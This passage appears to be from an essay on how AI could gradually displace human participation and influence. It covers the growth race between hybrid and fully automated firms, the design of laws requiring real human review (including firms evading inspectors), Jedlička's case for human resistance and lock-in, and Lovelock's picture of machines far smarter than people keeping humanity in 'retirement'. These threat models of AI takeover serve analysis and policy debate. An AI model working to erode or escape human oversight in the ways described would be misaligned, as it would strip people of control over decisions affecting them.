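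How quickly this happens depends on the size of the disadvantage. Suppose hybrid firms start with 99% of a market and grow by 8% a year, while fully automated firms start with 1% and grow by 10%. The automated firms need about 250 years to catch up. If hybrids grow by 10% and automated firms by 30%, they need less than 28 years. A hybrid kept by choice can therefore last a long time only if the human part slows its growth very little, and the disadvantage will probably increase as machines get faster.

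Kulveit and colleagues think people could also lose the power to make the choice. Governments now have to listen to citizens to some extent because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI to keep order might have just as little reason to listen when voters asked it to protect human jobs. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of their profits lobbying against such protection.

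### What a law or agreement would have to do

Baseball's umpires are safe from this kind of competition because one league makes the rules for every team, so no team can gain by replacing the umpire on its own. A law that protected hybrids would have to put companies, and eventually countries, in a similar position.

A rule requiring human participation would first have to define it as more than a signature. A reviewer needs enough time and information to reach a judgement, and the power to stop the decision. Inspectors would then have to check that reviewers were really judging, which is difficult when a firm can pay somebody to approve every decision without considering it.

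Breaking the law would also have to cost more than it saved. If a company could save $1 million a year by secretly dropping its reviewers and had a 10% chance of being caught each year, the fine would have to be over $10 million. As AI improved and the saving grew, the fine or the number of inspections would also have to grow. Kulveit and colleagues likewise warn that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They also suggest taxing income from AI to subsidise human participation, which would reduce the incentive to cheat.

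Finally, the rule would have to cover the main competitors. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if only some countries adopted it, the most powerful economies would be those where people had the least influence. An international agreement would need a way to detect cheating, and telling from outside whether an official or a program made a decision is much harder than counting missile silos. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI's influence will "serve mostly as stopgaps". One of their longer-term ideas is to give people AI delegates that argue for their interests and can keep up with other machines. This might protect human interests better than a slow human reviewer, but the delegate would do the thinking instead of the person.

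### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat society as almost passive. He points out that the feedback loops they describe all make the problem worse, whereas people have historically organised against technologies that threatened them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

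Resistance may fail, and Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Differences between countries could preserve hybrids in some places, but they also create the rivals that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Hybrids would be more likely to last if the countries that kept people involved were large and traded mainly with one another.

Jedlička argues more convincingly from what economists call lock-in, where an early decision becomes hard to reverse. In 1846 the British Parliament chose a standard width for railway tracks, and most of the world's railways still use it. Early laws on human oversight might last in the same way, especially if courts, insurers and professional bodies built their procedures around them. But a company that drops its human reviewers saves money even if its competitors keep theirs, whereas a railway that changes its track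 width on its own can no longer exchange trains with its neighbours. Oversight would be locked in only if dropping it cut a company off from something it needed, such as insurance or the right to sell in a large market.

### Lovelock's peaceful retirement

People could survive even if hybrids lose their human part. James Lovelock, the scientist known for the Gaia theory that living things help regulate the Earth's climate, expected people to coexist with fully artificial minds. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *Novacene*, he predicted machines that would become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He called them "cyborgs", but he meant beings made entirely of engineered materials.

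Lovelock thought these machines would have no reason to go to war with us because they too would need a cool planet. Organic life helps keep the Earth cool as the sun grows hotter, so the machines would preserve it, "initially at least". He hoped people could enjoy a "peaceful retirement", although he thought machines would see us much as we see plants and might put some of us on display.

In this future, people and machines share a planet but think separately, which supports Shostak's view that hybrids are a stage. The machines' need for a cool planet also gives people only weak protection, because plants and microbes do most of the cooling and machines could keep those without keeping us. They might also cool the planet another way, such as shading it from space, or move somewhere colder.
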